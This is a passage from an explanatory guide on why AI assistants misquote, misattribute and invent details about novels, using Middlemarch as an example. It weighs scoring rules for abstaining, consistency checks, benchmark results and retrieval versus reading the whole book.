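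GPT-4's wrong guesses were also more likely to be names from books it had memorised than from books it had not. An assistant that doesn't remember a minor novel may therefore answer with details from a better-known one.

Neither the name test nor extraction coverage measures recall of plot. Plot is easier to recall because a model can also learn it from summaries and criticism, so an assistant that cannot quote a much-discussed novel may still summarise it well. A little-read novel has few summaries to learn from, so an assistant is almost as likely to get its plot wrong as its wording.

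### Naming the author of a quotation

Readers often have a quotation and want to know who wrote it, as the essayist did with the passage from *Playground*. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to name the author of quotations of 5 to 30 words without a search tool. The quotations came from a general collection, not only from books.

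The best models named the right author for about 25 to 27 per cent of nearly 8,000 quotations, and for 21 to 23 per cent of a second set of similar size. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10 per cent on both sets. Newer models may do better, and the researchers had turned off extended reasoning in every model that allowed it. Still, an assistant built on even the best of these models would probably be wrong about three times in four if it always named an author.

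Accuracy rose with the author's fame, which the researchers estimated from the number of Google results for the name. To control for fame, they matched authors so that each racial and gender group had nearly identical average fame, but the gaps in accuracy between groups remained. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first set, and models were consistently least accurate for Black women. Berman and colleagues also checked how often each quotation appears on the web alongside its author's name. The averages were similar across groups, so this does not seem to explain the gaps, and the researchers don't offer another explanation.

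The models also left authors out. When asked to summarise the context in which a quotation was written, GPT-5.1 named the right author only 13 per cent of the time, about half as often as when it was asked directly who the author was. It gave no name for 47 per cent of the quotations by White men and 64 per cent of those by Black women. Leaving out a name is not an invention, and is sometimes sensible, but the answers to the direct question show that the model could have identified some of these authors. An assistant that handles quotations should therefore treat "who wrote this?" as a separate question, rather than rely on a general answer to include the name.

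### Why longer quotations fail

Small chances of error add up quickly as a quotation gets longer. If a model gets each word right with probability q, independently of the others, a quotation of n words is exact with probability qⁿ. Small differences in q have large effects:

| Accuracy per word | 10 words | 30 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | under 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
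| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If an assistant recalled each word with 99 per cent accuracy, it would correctly quote the first ten words of the Prelude to *Middlemarch*, "Who that cares much to know the history of man", about nine times in ten. The full sentence is nearly 70 words long, and the assistant would get all of it right only about half the time.

In practice, errors depend on one another. When a model has memorised a passage thoroughly, every word is close to certain, and even a long quotation can come out whole. When it only half-remembers a passage, one wrong word affects its predictions of the words that follow, so the rest may drift away from the original. Measurements by Cooper and colleagues quantify the difference. To reproduce 50 tokens exactly in half its tries, a model must give the right token an average probability of about 98.6 per cent. At their threshold of one exact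 reproduction in a thousand tries, the average is about 87 per cent.

A reader can't see when an assistant has misquoted a book from memory, because a quotation with one word changed is as fluent as the original. It may even be more fluent, since the words a model substitutes tend to be more predictable than the author's. The simplest precaution is to quote less. If a reader wants the point of a long paragraph, an assistant working from memory can paraphrase it and quote a single phrase, or nothing.

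### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a 74 per cent chance of being exact is good enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Kalai and colleagues use a simple scoring rule for this, based on the old idea of penalising errors, for which they cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

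p − (1 − p) × L

An answer is worth giving if this is more than zero, the score for declining. Multiplying out gives p + pL > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives the rule:

answer only if p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, as on most benchmarks, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns (L = 1), the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 75 per cent for L = 3 and 90 per cent for L = 9.

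The formula doesn't determine L. Someone settling a friendly argument about Fred Vincy's horse loses little from a wrong name. Steven Rosenbaum lost speaking events and paid for a corrected edition, so for a writer checking quotations L could be 9 or much higher. Errors also harm people who never used the assistant, such as librarians who search for books that don't exist, so a developer who considers only the user's convenience will set L too low.

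Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L = 3 points, and a reader asks what Eliot says in the Finale of *Middlemarch* about Dorothea's influence on other people. The model has a 60 per cent chance of reproducing the sentence exactly and a 95 per cent chance of getting its meaning right. Quoting would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the assistant should withhold the exact wording. A correct paraphrase gets only half credit because it is less useful to someone who wanted the sentence. Paraphrasing would score 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.325 points on average, so the assistant should offer a paraphrase.

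Having a paraphrase available also raises the standard for quoting. If the assistant has nothing else to offer, a 75 per cent chance of being right is enough to justify a quotation. If it could instead give a paraphrase worth 0.325 points, the chance has to exceed 83 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy per word, this reduces the longest quotation it should give from 28 words to 18.

Half credit for a paraphrase is an arbitrary figure, and sometimes far too generous. A paraphrase is almost useless to a student who needs a sentence to analyse, and useless to an editor checking a proof. In those cases the assistant should say that it needs the text.

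### Asking the model twice

The rule depends on p, which an assistant can't know directly. One common way to estimate p is *consistency sampling*, asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

Suppose a model asked to name Fred's horse gives the right answer, "Diamond", 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong names 10 per cent of the time. Two answers will both be "Diamond" in 16 per cent of cases and will match on a wrong name in 6 per cent. If the assistant replies only when two answers match, it will be right in 16 cases out of 22, or 73 per cent. If it requires three matching answers, it will be right 91 per cent of the time, but it will reply to only 7 per cent of such questions.

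The method works here because the model's wrong answers vary. If its only wrong answer were "Captain", with a probability of 60 per cent, two matching answers would be right only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single answer. Widely repeated misquotations pose this danger, since a model may have learned the wrong version better than the right one. Chang and colleagues found that wrong names tend to come from famous books, which poses the same danger.

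In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a version of consistency sampling on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer was kept. Otherwise it was replaced with "I don't know".

In a second run, the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, stated as credit for abstaining, which sets the same threshold as a penalty for errors. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75 per cent credit for "I don't know". They tried penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives each model's accuracy when the question stated no rule, followed by its average score with a penalty of 1.

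| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score | Score with check | Score with penalty stated | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can also work out from the table how many errors the check removed. The check is worthwhile even for people who mind errors only a little, because it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to about 14 per cent of the questions, while its right answers fell by 7 points.

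Stating the penalty helped all four models, and so did the check. The check helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 considerably more than stating the penalty did, while the two were about equally effective for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Combining them gave every model its best score. The researchers used each model's default settings and don't present the results as a controlled comparison of the models.

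The results at higher penalties showed that the models were bad at estimating their own chances of being right. As the stated penalty rose, they abstained more often, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Telling a model to answer only when it is at least 90 per cent sure therefore does not produce answers that are right 90 per cent of the time.

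The check needs three calls to the model instead of one, which adds cost and delay. Quotations also need a stricter comparison, because a model might reasonably judge "the history of man" and "the history of mankind" consistent, since they mean the same thing. A few lines of code can compare the two versions word by word and keep only the words that match. Even then, a match shows only that the model recalls the words consistently, and they may still be wrong.

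### Giving a less specific answer

Declining to answer can reduce hallucination, but an assistant that declines too often is useless. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge across a wide range of subjects, found examples of both. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8 per cent of the questions. Llama declined far more of the rest, and it hallucinated on 30 per cent of all questions, compared with 59 per cent for Gemma. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information. If asked for the name of Fred's horse, for example, an assistant could direct the user to the free text at Project Gutenberg.

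The assistant can also say something less specific that is still true. If it isn't sure of the horse's name, it can say that Fred buys a horse that lames itself before he can sell it. If it isn't sure that Patricia Beer's study came out in 1974, it can say "in the 1970s".

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) names this move after the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in a cooperative conversation try to give as much information as is needed, but to assert only what they have grounds for. When these aims conflict, a careful speaker gives up some detail. For example, someone who can't remember that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria can say he was born in Australia.

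The researchers wanted to know whether a language model contains the information it would need to do the same. They used Pythia, a family of base models whose entire training text is public, so they could check how often a name appears in that text. They mixed real people, companies and products with invented ones that had similar-sounding names. Then they had the models complete sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in".

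Using only a model's internal activity, a simple statistical classifier could usually distinguish the real names from the invented ones. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, it scored a randomly chosen real name above an invented one more than 90 per cent of the time. A second classifier could predict whether the model was about to write something specific or general. Yet the models strongly favoured specific completions even for invented names, including when the researchers offered a correct general alternative. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models contain both pieces of information but do not use one to control the other. Nguyen and colleagues found similar results for abstention.

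Pythia is an old family of small models, and its developers never trained it to hold a conversation, so a current assistant may well fall back on less specific answers more often than Pythia does. Srinivas and colleagues have not yet developed a training method based on their finding. For now, a developer can ask for less specific answers in the system prompt or have a program choose among several versions of an answer.

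An assistant can use the scoring rule to choose between those versions. With L at 3, the exact sentence from the Finale scored −0.6 and the paraphrase 0.325. A vaguer reply, that the Finale reflects on how Dorothea's life affected others, might be 99 per cent likely to be correct but worth only a tenth of a point to the reader, so it scores about 0.07. The best answer is often somewhere between the most exact and the vaguest, and an assistant that always gives the vaguest will be accurate but tell the reader little.

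Removing detail doesn't correct an answer whose central claim is wrong. If a model has invented a trial for Raffles, the vaguer claim that he "gets into trouble with the law" may also be invented. The less specific statement has to be one the model has better grounds for, such as that Raffles dies. If the model paraphrases a quotation, it must also remove the quotation marks.

### How often current models guess

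The research firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The model has no search tool or supplied text. Under its instructions, it should answer only if it is confident, and declining is better than a wrong answer.

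Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partly correct answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8. The test's *hallucination rate* is then

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, and one that declines every question has a rate of zero. Giving a less specific answer lowers the rate, because partly correct answers count in the denominator but not the numerator.

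In autumn 2026, leading models varied widely in how often they guessed on questions they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, gives the lowest rate, 4 per cent, to both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon from Google. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The next lowest rate after Google's models, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions, so a low rate is not a sign of knowledge.

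Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model in the test, answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly at its highest setting. It also had the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 12 per cent of all the questions. It missed only 21 per cent, so its hallucination rate must have been over half. It gives wrong answers fairly rarely because it knows most of the answers, not because it is good at declining.

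Models have improved a great deal on this test in a year. Jackson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. The best score was 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, and hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent respectively. The current version is also harder, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

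The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each error, and a developer who considers errors more serious may prefer a different model. For example, an imaginary, more cautious model might answer half of the questions correctly and have a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, which would make it wrong on 2 per cent of all questions. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores 0.67 points per question and the cautious model 0.48. With a penalty of 3, they are almost level, at 0.43 and 0.44. With a penalty of 9, Fable scores −0.29 and the cautious model 0.32.

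Neither model's figures would apply directly to questions about novels. The test covers the humanities, but Jackson and colleagues excluded questions that depend on a particular source, such as those about publishing details and page numbers. Exact quotations, minor characters and the dates of critical studies are much the same kind of fact, so a developer would have to measure a model's guessing on those separately.

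## Answering questions from the text of the book

A reader of *Middlemarch* may ask whether the banker Bulstrode killed his blackmailer, Raffles, who falls ill and dies in his care at Stone Court. In chapter 70 the doctor, Lydgate, leaves opium with exact instructions on when to stop, and forbids alcohol. Bulstrode has his housekeeper nurse Raffles overnight without telling her when to stop the opium, and later gives her the key to the brandy. By morning Raffles is dying, and Eliot never says outright what killed him. An assistant that has the novel in its input can give this answer and cite the chapter, provided the model receives the right pages and uses them.

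### Preparing the text

The developer first has to choose an edition. When Eliot revised *Middlemarch* for the one-volume edition of 1874, she cut a sentence from the Finale that partly blamed Dorothea's mistakes on a society that approved of marriages between sickly men and girls less than half their age. A quotation of that sentence is correct for the first edition, but would look invented if someone searched for it in the later one. The assistant should therefore tell readers which edition it uses.

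Free copies of books also contain material that isn't part of the book. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) cleaned up NarrativeQA, a widely used 2018 test made from books and film scripts. They removed Project Gutenberg notices, licences and web formatting, which shortened the average text by about 3,000 tokens. Eight of the 177 books in the part of the test used for scoring did not match their summaries. A file with the right title can contain the wrong text, so someone should check its contents.

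The next step is to divide the book into chapters and scenes. In *Story Ribbons*, Yeh, Menon and colleagues (2025) did this for 36 literary works with a program that charts where characters appear and how they interact. To their surprise, finding the chapters was the only step that needed a person, because the language model skipped some. A few lines of ordinary code can find the chapters in *Middlemarch*, since all 86 of them, the Prelude and the Finale have plain headings. Each chapter opens with an epigraph, often by another writer. The code should label the epigraphs, or the assistant may credit Eliot with someone else's verse.

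Scenes are harder because novels rarely mark them. The literary scholars on the *Story Ribbons* team defined a new scene by a change of location and put that definition in the model's instructions. But only 73 per cent of the 3,796 scene breaks followed a change of location. At the others, a character had usually arrived or left, or the conversation had changed subject. These inconsistencies do little harm if every paragraph keeps a label that gives its place in the book, such as "chapter 70, paragraph 12". Page numbers make poor labels because they differ between printings.

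A list of the names used for each character is also worth making, so that a search for one name can find the others. The model that Yeh and colleagues used often failed to recognise "Jane", "Jane Bennet" and "Miss Bennet" as one person in *Pride and Prejudice*, so they had a second model merge the duplicates. In *Middlemarch*, Dorothea is "Miss Brooke", then "Mrs Casaubon", and "Dodo" to her sister, while Raffles calls Bulstrode "Nick".

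Yeh and colleagues checked the results against two published study guides for six well-known works, using one chapter or act from the beginning, middle and end of each. Their program found about 90 per cent of the events in each guide and put them all in the right order. The model may have drawn some of those plots from its training data, though the program did about as well on lesser-known books in other checks.

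### Getting a long novel into the model

*Middlemarch* has about 316,000 words, or roughly 420,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. The seven novels used in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) averaged 1.23 tokens per word, which would make *Middlemarch* about 390,000 tokens. Models divide text differently, so a developer should count the tokens with the chosen model's tokenizer.

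On either estimate, the novel fits in a context window of one million tokens, with plenty of room for the conversation. A window of 272,000 tokens holds only about two thirds of it. If the software silently drops the rest, the model receives a copy of *Middlemarch* that ends with Raffles still alive and Dorothea still a widow. It may then answer a question about the ending from memory, or mistake the last event in the shortened text for the end of the book. When a book is too long, the software should stop with an error, and the developer should use retrieval instead.

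In the most common form of retrieval, a program cuts the book into chunks of a few hundred tokens. It converts each chunk, and the reader's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*). The program then gives the model the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models with questions about whole novels, supplied the three closest chunks of 512 tokens each. Three such chunks would be less than 0.4 per cent of *Middlemarch*.

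### Why searches fail on novels

Embeddings work well when the answer resembles the question, as it often does in a manual or an encyclopedia. They work less well on novels. In the scene of Raffles's last night in *Middlemarch*, for example, "he" is sometimes Raffles and sometimes Bulstrode, and a chunk from the middle of the scene may name neither. A program can reduce the problem by adding a line to each chunk that gives the chapter number and names the characters present.

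The evidence is also spread out. To answer the question about Bulstrode fully, the model needs four passages: Lydgate's orders, Bulstrode's failure to pass them on, the handing over of the key, and what people in the town later make of the death. If a search finds each passage 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will find all four only 41 per cent of the time. With only three, the model can still write a fluent answer, and a reader won't be able to tell from it what is missing.

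Some of the passages that match a question best are unreliable. In chapter 71 of Middlemarch, the townspeople trade theories about Raffles's death, and many suspect that Bulstrode's loan of £1,000 to Lydgate was a bribe. A question about how Raffles died may match a character's accusation more closely than the scene at his bedside, and a model that receives only the accusation could report gossip as fact. The problem is worse in novels with an unreliable first-person narrator, because the passage that corrects a false account may come hundreds of pages later.

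Questions about events that never happen are the hardest to answer by search. Bulstrode is disgraced and leaves the town, but he never stands trial, and no sentence in the novel states this. A search for "trial" still returns the nearest passages, some perhaps about the hardships that Victorian characters call trials. To say with confidence that there is no trial, the model needs all the text after Raffles's death.

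### Whole text and retrieval compared

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches with 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. They tested twelve models, some both with and without extended reasoning. After a single search, every model scored between 43.5 and 52.3 per cent. The narrow range suggests that the search limited the better models, which could not use passages it had failed to retrieve.

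When the models could search up to eight times, with new wording each time, their scores spread out, ranging from 40 to 65 per cent. At least one model could now answer 73 per cent of the questions that all of them had failed after a single search. But models that had often given wrong answers after one search tended to gain less from further searches. Du and colleagues suggest that overconfident models stop searching too early. The tendency to guess, which leads models to invent details when answering from memory, also seems to hurt their performance when they have the book available.

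Supplying the whole text gave the best results for models that could handle it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 72.1, both well above the best score with repeated searches. GPT-4.1 mini has the same one-million-token window but scored only 49.6 per cent with the whole text, no better than with searches. A large window therefore does not guarantee that a model can use everything in it.

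These models date from 2025. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison, run in November 2026 on 4,708 questions from four tests of novel reading. Two of the tests were *LiteraryQA* and the English part of *SagaScale*. The others were *NovelQA*, whose questions people wrote, and *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose questions take one to four steps of reasoning. The strongest model tested was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

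Researchers gave GLM-5.3 either the whole book or search tools, including a search by meaning, a search for exact words and a way to open any range of lines. They also trained MEMENTO, a model about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, to use the same tools and keep notes on what it found. MEMENTO never held more than 20,000 tokens at once.

| Test (number of questions) | GLM-5.3, whole book | GLM-5.3, searching | MEMENTO, searching |
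|---|---|---|---|
| LiteraryQA (1,940) | 76.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| NovelHopQA (426) | 75.8% | 43.4% | 72.8% |
| NovelQA (2,305) | 71.9% | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| SagaScale, English (37) | 75.7% | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| All questions | 74.3% | 69.3% | 67.8% |
| Cost per question | 27 cents | 10 cents | 1 cent |

Reading the whole book gave the best results overall, but its advantage came mainly from two of the four tests. On *NovelQA*, searching did just as well. Searching can also work for questions with several steps. GLM-5.3 did poorly when it searched on *NovelHopQA*, but the much smaller MEMENTO nearly matched the whole-book score there by searching. MEMENTO had trained on other questions from the same test and had learned to write down its findings before its context window filled up. GLM-5.3 rarely took useful notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took none, often failed to give its answer in the required form,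 and scored 13.1 per cent. The SagaScale row has only 37 questions, and GLM-5.3's two scores there differ by just six answers.

Even the best of these systems got about a quarter of the questions wrong, and the scores don't separate invented answers from incomplete ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may well do better. By the end of its training, MEMENTO marked only 30 to 40 per cent of its wrong answers as doubtful, so its confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right.

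A developer with a one-million-token model should supply all of *Middlemarch* when a question concerns motives, the order of events or something that may never happen in the novel. A search is enough to find the name of Fred Vincy's horse. If the novel doesn't fit in the model's context window, the assistant should search several times and then read whole chapters around the best matches, so that the model has the context to identify who is speaking and what comes next.

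### Giving the answer with its location

The developer can instruct the model to attach one of the paragraph labels prepared earlier to each statement about the plot. A program then fetches those paragraphs from the stored text and shows them beside the answer, so the model doesn't have to copy them. A label that doesn't exist in the book is an immediate sign of an error. Even when the label exists, the paragraph may not support the statement, so a person or another program still has to compare the two.

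A good answer to the question about Raffles would explain that Eliot leaves the cause of his death uncertain. It would cite chapter 70 for Lydgate's orders and Bulstrode's conduct, and chapter 71 for the town's suspicions, without presenting those suspicions as fact. A reader who thinks Bulstrode is morally guilty of murder can make a strong case from the same paragraphs, and the assistant can help.

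No single paragraph can prove that something never happens in a book, such as Bulstrode standing trial, so an assistant giving a negative answer should state how much of the book it has read. If the whole text was in the context window, it can fairly answer, "There is no trial in the novel." If it searched the book instead, it can say only that it found no trial in the passages it read, and it could look through the remaining chapters before it replies.

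### When the model remembers another version

A model that has the text of a book still draws on its memory, which can differ from the text. In L. Frank Baum's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy wears silver shoes. In the 1939 film she wears ruby slippers, which far more people have written about. A model may answer "ruby" even with the novel in its input, particularly if a search has failed to find the sentence about the shoes.

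Summaries cause subtler mistakes. A short study guide might reduce the night at Stone Court to "Bulstrode murders Raffles". If a model has learned that sentence from many websites, it may treat chapter 70 as confirmation and leave out Eliot's ambiguity. The answer can still cite the correct chapter, which makes it more convincing.

Models' memory of books has also made it difficult to test how well they read. When Du and colleagues wrote the *SagaScale* questions, they put each one to four leading models without the book and discarded it if any of the four got it right. They cut the set from 11,584 questions to 1,124, mostly through this check. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7 per cent without the text. The check shows how much the models already knew about these novels, all of which have encyclopedia entries, but it doesn't measure how often that knowledge overrides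 a text that contradicts it.

A developer can measure how often an assistant answers from memory instead of the supplied text by altering a private copy of the book. For example, the developer could change the name of Fred's horse from "Diamond" to "Captain" throughout *Middlemarch*, supply the altered text and ask for the horse's name. An answer of "Diamond" would come from memory. Changing a few dozen minor details would give an error rate for that assistant and that book. The test is somewhat artificial, because a model might notice the change and reasonably mention both names. The instructions should therefore make clear that the question is about the supplied edition.

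### Tests with a missing quotation

Readers also ask for evidence, such as a passage that supports an interpretation. Thai and Iyyer tested this with published literary criticism. They took 292 extracts in which a critic quotes one of seven novels, removed the quotation, and asked each model to supply the missing passage, given the extract and the full text of the novel. The novels averaged about 86,000 tokens, much shorter than *Middlemarch*.

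The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right passage 64.7 per cent of the time. One of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read the novels, tried 40 of the extracts with a searchable copy of each book. The expert got 22 right in the detailed results (the paper's abstract gives a slightly lower score), and Gemini got 25. The expert took 12 minutes per extract and Gemini took 45 seconds. With only 40 extracts and one expert, a difference of three is too small to show that the model is better at the task.

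Retrieval by embeddings scored only 4.5 per cent on the full set. A critic's remark about melodrama or class shares few words with the passage it describes, so a method that searches for similar text has little to match. When the critic's own sentences repeated words from the quotation, as they do in close reading, Gemini's score rose to about 80 per cent.

Many of the mistakes were reasonable. In one extract, a critic of *Frankenstein* discusses how the court ignores Elizabeth's defence of the servant Justine. The critic had quoted a line about Victor Frankenstein's preoccupations, but Gemini and the expert both chose the sentence on the crowd's reaction to Elizabeth's speech, which would have served a reader well. In another extract, about the villain Chillingworth in *The Scarlet Letter*, three leading models picked a plain description of his appearance. The expert considered that passage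 but chose one with the melodrama the critic mentions.

The models also supplied passages that were too long. On average, Gemini's were three times as long as the missing quotation and the expert's about twice as long, although the instructions set a limit of five sentences. A long extract is more likely to contain the right words, but the reader then has to find them. Still, even a 2025 model with the full text could realistically be asked to support an interpretation with a real passage. The best open-weight model in the test, DeepSeek-R1, managed this only 29 per cent of the time, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

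### Grading answers and summaries

The older reading tests graded a model's answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer, which gives low scores to correct answers that are worded differently. For example, "He dies at Stone Court" and "Raffles does not survive his illness" share almost no words.

Bonomo and colleagues measured how much this matters. They first repaired NarrativeQA, whose questions came from summaries and contained many mistakes. They dropped the film scripts, plays and mismatched books, and used a language model to correct faulty questions and answers, which left 3,785 questions on 138 books. They then collected seven models' answers to 500 of the questions, and two of the researchers scored every answer from 1 to 5. They compared the order in which various automatic methods ranked the models with the order given by the human scores, on a scale where 1 means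 an identical order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| Grading method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | 0.06 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.06 |
| METEOR, which allows for synonyms and word endings | 0.44 |
| Language models given the reference answers | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| Language models also given a summary of the book | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The best grader was Prometheus 2, a small model trained for evaluation. It ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku first, while all the methods based on wording ranked that model sixth. A developer who relied on matching words would have rejected what was probably the best model. These figures are rough because only seven models were ranked, and the true agreement for Prometheus 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.98. It still makes sense that giving the grader a summary helps, since the grader can then accept a right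 answer that the reference omits. Matching words does suit quotations, because the reader asked for the exact words.

Summaries are harder to grade because they contain many statements. Two early tests, both from 2024, relied on slow and expensive human work. In NoCha, models had to tell true claims about a novel from false ones, and in FABLES, people checked the claims in AI-written summaries of whole books. *LongNovel* (2026) produced much of its material automatically and had people revise the part used for scoring. It draws on 29 Chinese novels and on chapters of English ones, in lengths from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and sorts the errors in summaries into eight types. The examples here apply these types to *Middlemarch*.

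| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | Dorothea's second husband is Fred Vincy |
| Wrong number | Bulstrode lends Lydgate £100 |
| Wrong relationship | Celia is Dorothea's cousin |
| Reversed logic | Casaubon's will rewards Dorothea for marrying Will Ladislaw |
| Wrong event | Raffles drowns |
| Wrong time | Dorothea marries Will before Casaubon dies |
| Wrong cause | Dorothea loses Casaubon's fortune through debt |
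| Fabricated event | Raffles stands trial for blackmail |

The test measures how well a model can spot such errors, not how often summaries contain them. Half the summaries were faithful and half were not, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. At the longest length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83 per cent, GPT-5.2 74 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67 per cent. That part of the test has only 100 summaries, so the best score has a margin of error of about seven or eight points either way.

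In some of the failures, models marked an accurate summary as wrong because it used different words from the novel or left out a minor detail. An assistant that checks its own summaries with another model will therefore remove some true statements along with the false ones.

Checking a summary piece by piece against matching parts of the book raised GPT-5.2's score slightly at 64,000 tokens, from 81 to 83 per cent, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 68 to 51. This method rejects the whole summary if even one piece is wrongly marked as false, so a model that makes frequent mistakes does worse the more pieces it has to judge. Training on similar examples was more dependable. It raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 48 to 76 per cent at the longest length.

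### Answers that stop where the reader has stopped

Someone halfway through *Middlemarch* may want to know who Raffles is without learning that he dies. Ask this Book, which Amazon added to its Kindle software in December 2025, answers questions about a book the reader has bought or borrowed. According to Amazon (2025), in an announcement updated in July 2026, the answers use only information up to the reader's current position, unless the reader chooses to ask about the whole book. A related feature, Story So Far, recaps the book up to the same point. Smith (2026), in *Your Kindle Just Got A Cool New Feature In June 2026*, reported that Story So Far arrived that month.

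In July, Ask this Book was available only to US customers using the Kindle app on Apple's mobile devices, and it covered thousands of best-selling books in English. Amazon promised to extend it to Kindle devices and Android later in the year. TechRadar's *Amazon's 'Ask this book' feature is finally rolling out to Kindles* has since reported that the Kindle version is coming, though perhaps not to every model or region.

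Amazon describes both the answers and the recaps as "spoiler-free" but gives no figures for how often they reveal later events or get the plot wrong. In December 2025 its Prime Video service withdrew AI-made video recaps of television series after viewers found factual errors in the one for *Fallout*. Those errors are weak evidence of how accurate Ask this Book is, because it is a different product, but they are a good reason to want measurements.

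Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Living the Novel*, tested a spoiler limit in a system that lets readers talk to a novel's characters. A language model first goes through the book and builds an index of characters, places and events, each with a time in the story. The reader picks a moment in the plot, and the program discards all later entries before it passes any information to the model that plays the character.

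The researchers tested it on Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. They set the story to an early moment and asked 100 questions about later events, to which the right response was that the character did not know. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the replies. The full system responded correctly 90.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87.2 per cent with the index but without special training for the characters. Systems without the index, including one built on GPT-4o, scored 27 to 42 per cent, so the index made by far the largest difference.

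Huang and colleagues describe the index as "architecturally incapable of leaking spoilers", yet the full system failed on about one question in eleven. The index limits only what the program retrieves, and the model may have learned the plot of a famous novel in training. Spoilers could also get through if the first model assigned the wrong dates to events. The results come from one book and an automatic grader. The system might leak less about a little-known or newly published novel, because the model would remember less of it.

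Someone who adapts this method for ordinary readers would also have to label each fact in the index with the paragraph where the book first discloses it. *Living the Novel* sorts events by when they happen in the story, which suits a conversation with a character, but readers learn about events in the order of the pages. Bulstrode made his money dishonestly decades before *Middlemarch* begins, though Eliot doesn't tell the whole story until chapter 61, so a limit based on story time would reveal his secret to someone on chapter 10.

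Everything else the developer has prepared needs the same care. A list of names that includes "Mrs Casaubon" reveals Dorothea's first marriage to a reader who has just met "Miss Brooke", so the program has to cut the list at the reader's position too. Refusals can also be spoilers. If someone on chapter 20 asks whether Casaubon dies, "I can't tell you that yet" strongly hints that he does. It is safer to reply that he is alive at that point in the book, and to use the same wording for characters who survive to the end.

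## Producing quotations that match the original word for word

In chapter 72 of *Middlemarch*, Dorothea wants to defend Lydgate, a doctor the town suspects of taking a bribe. "What do we live for," she asks, "if it is not to make life less difficult to each other?" People often misquote the ending as "for each other", which sounds more natural today. An assistant asked for Dorothea's exact words could give either version.

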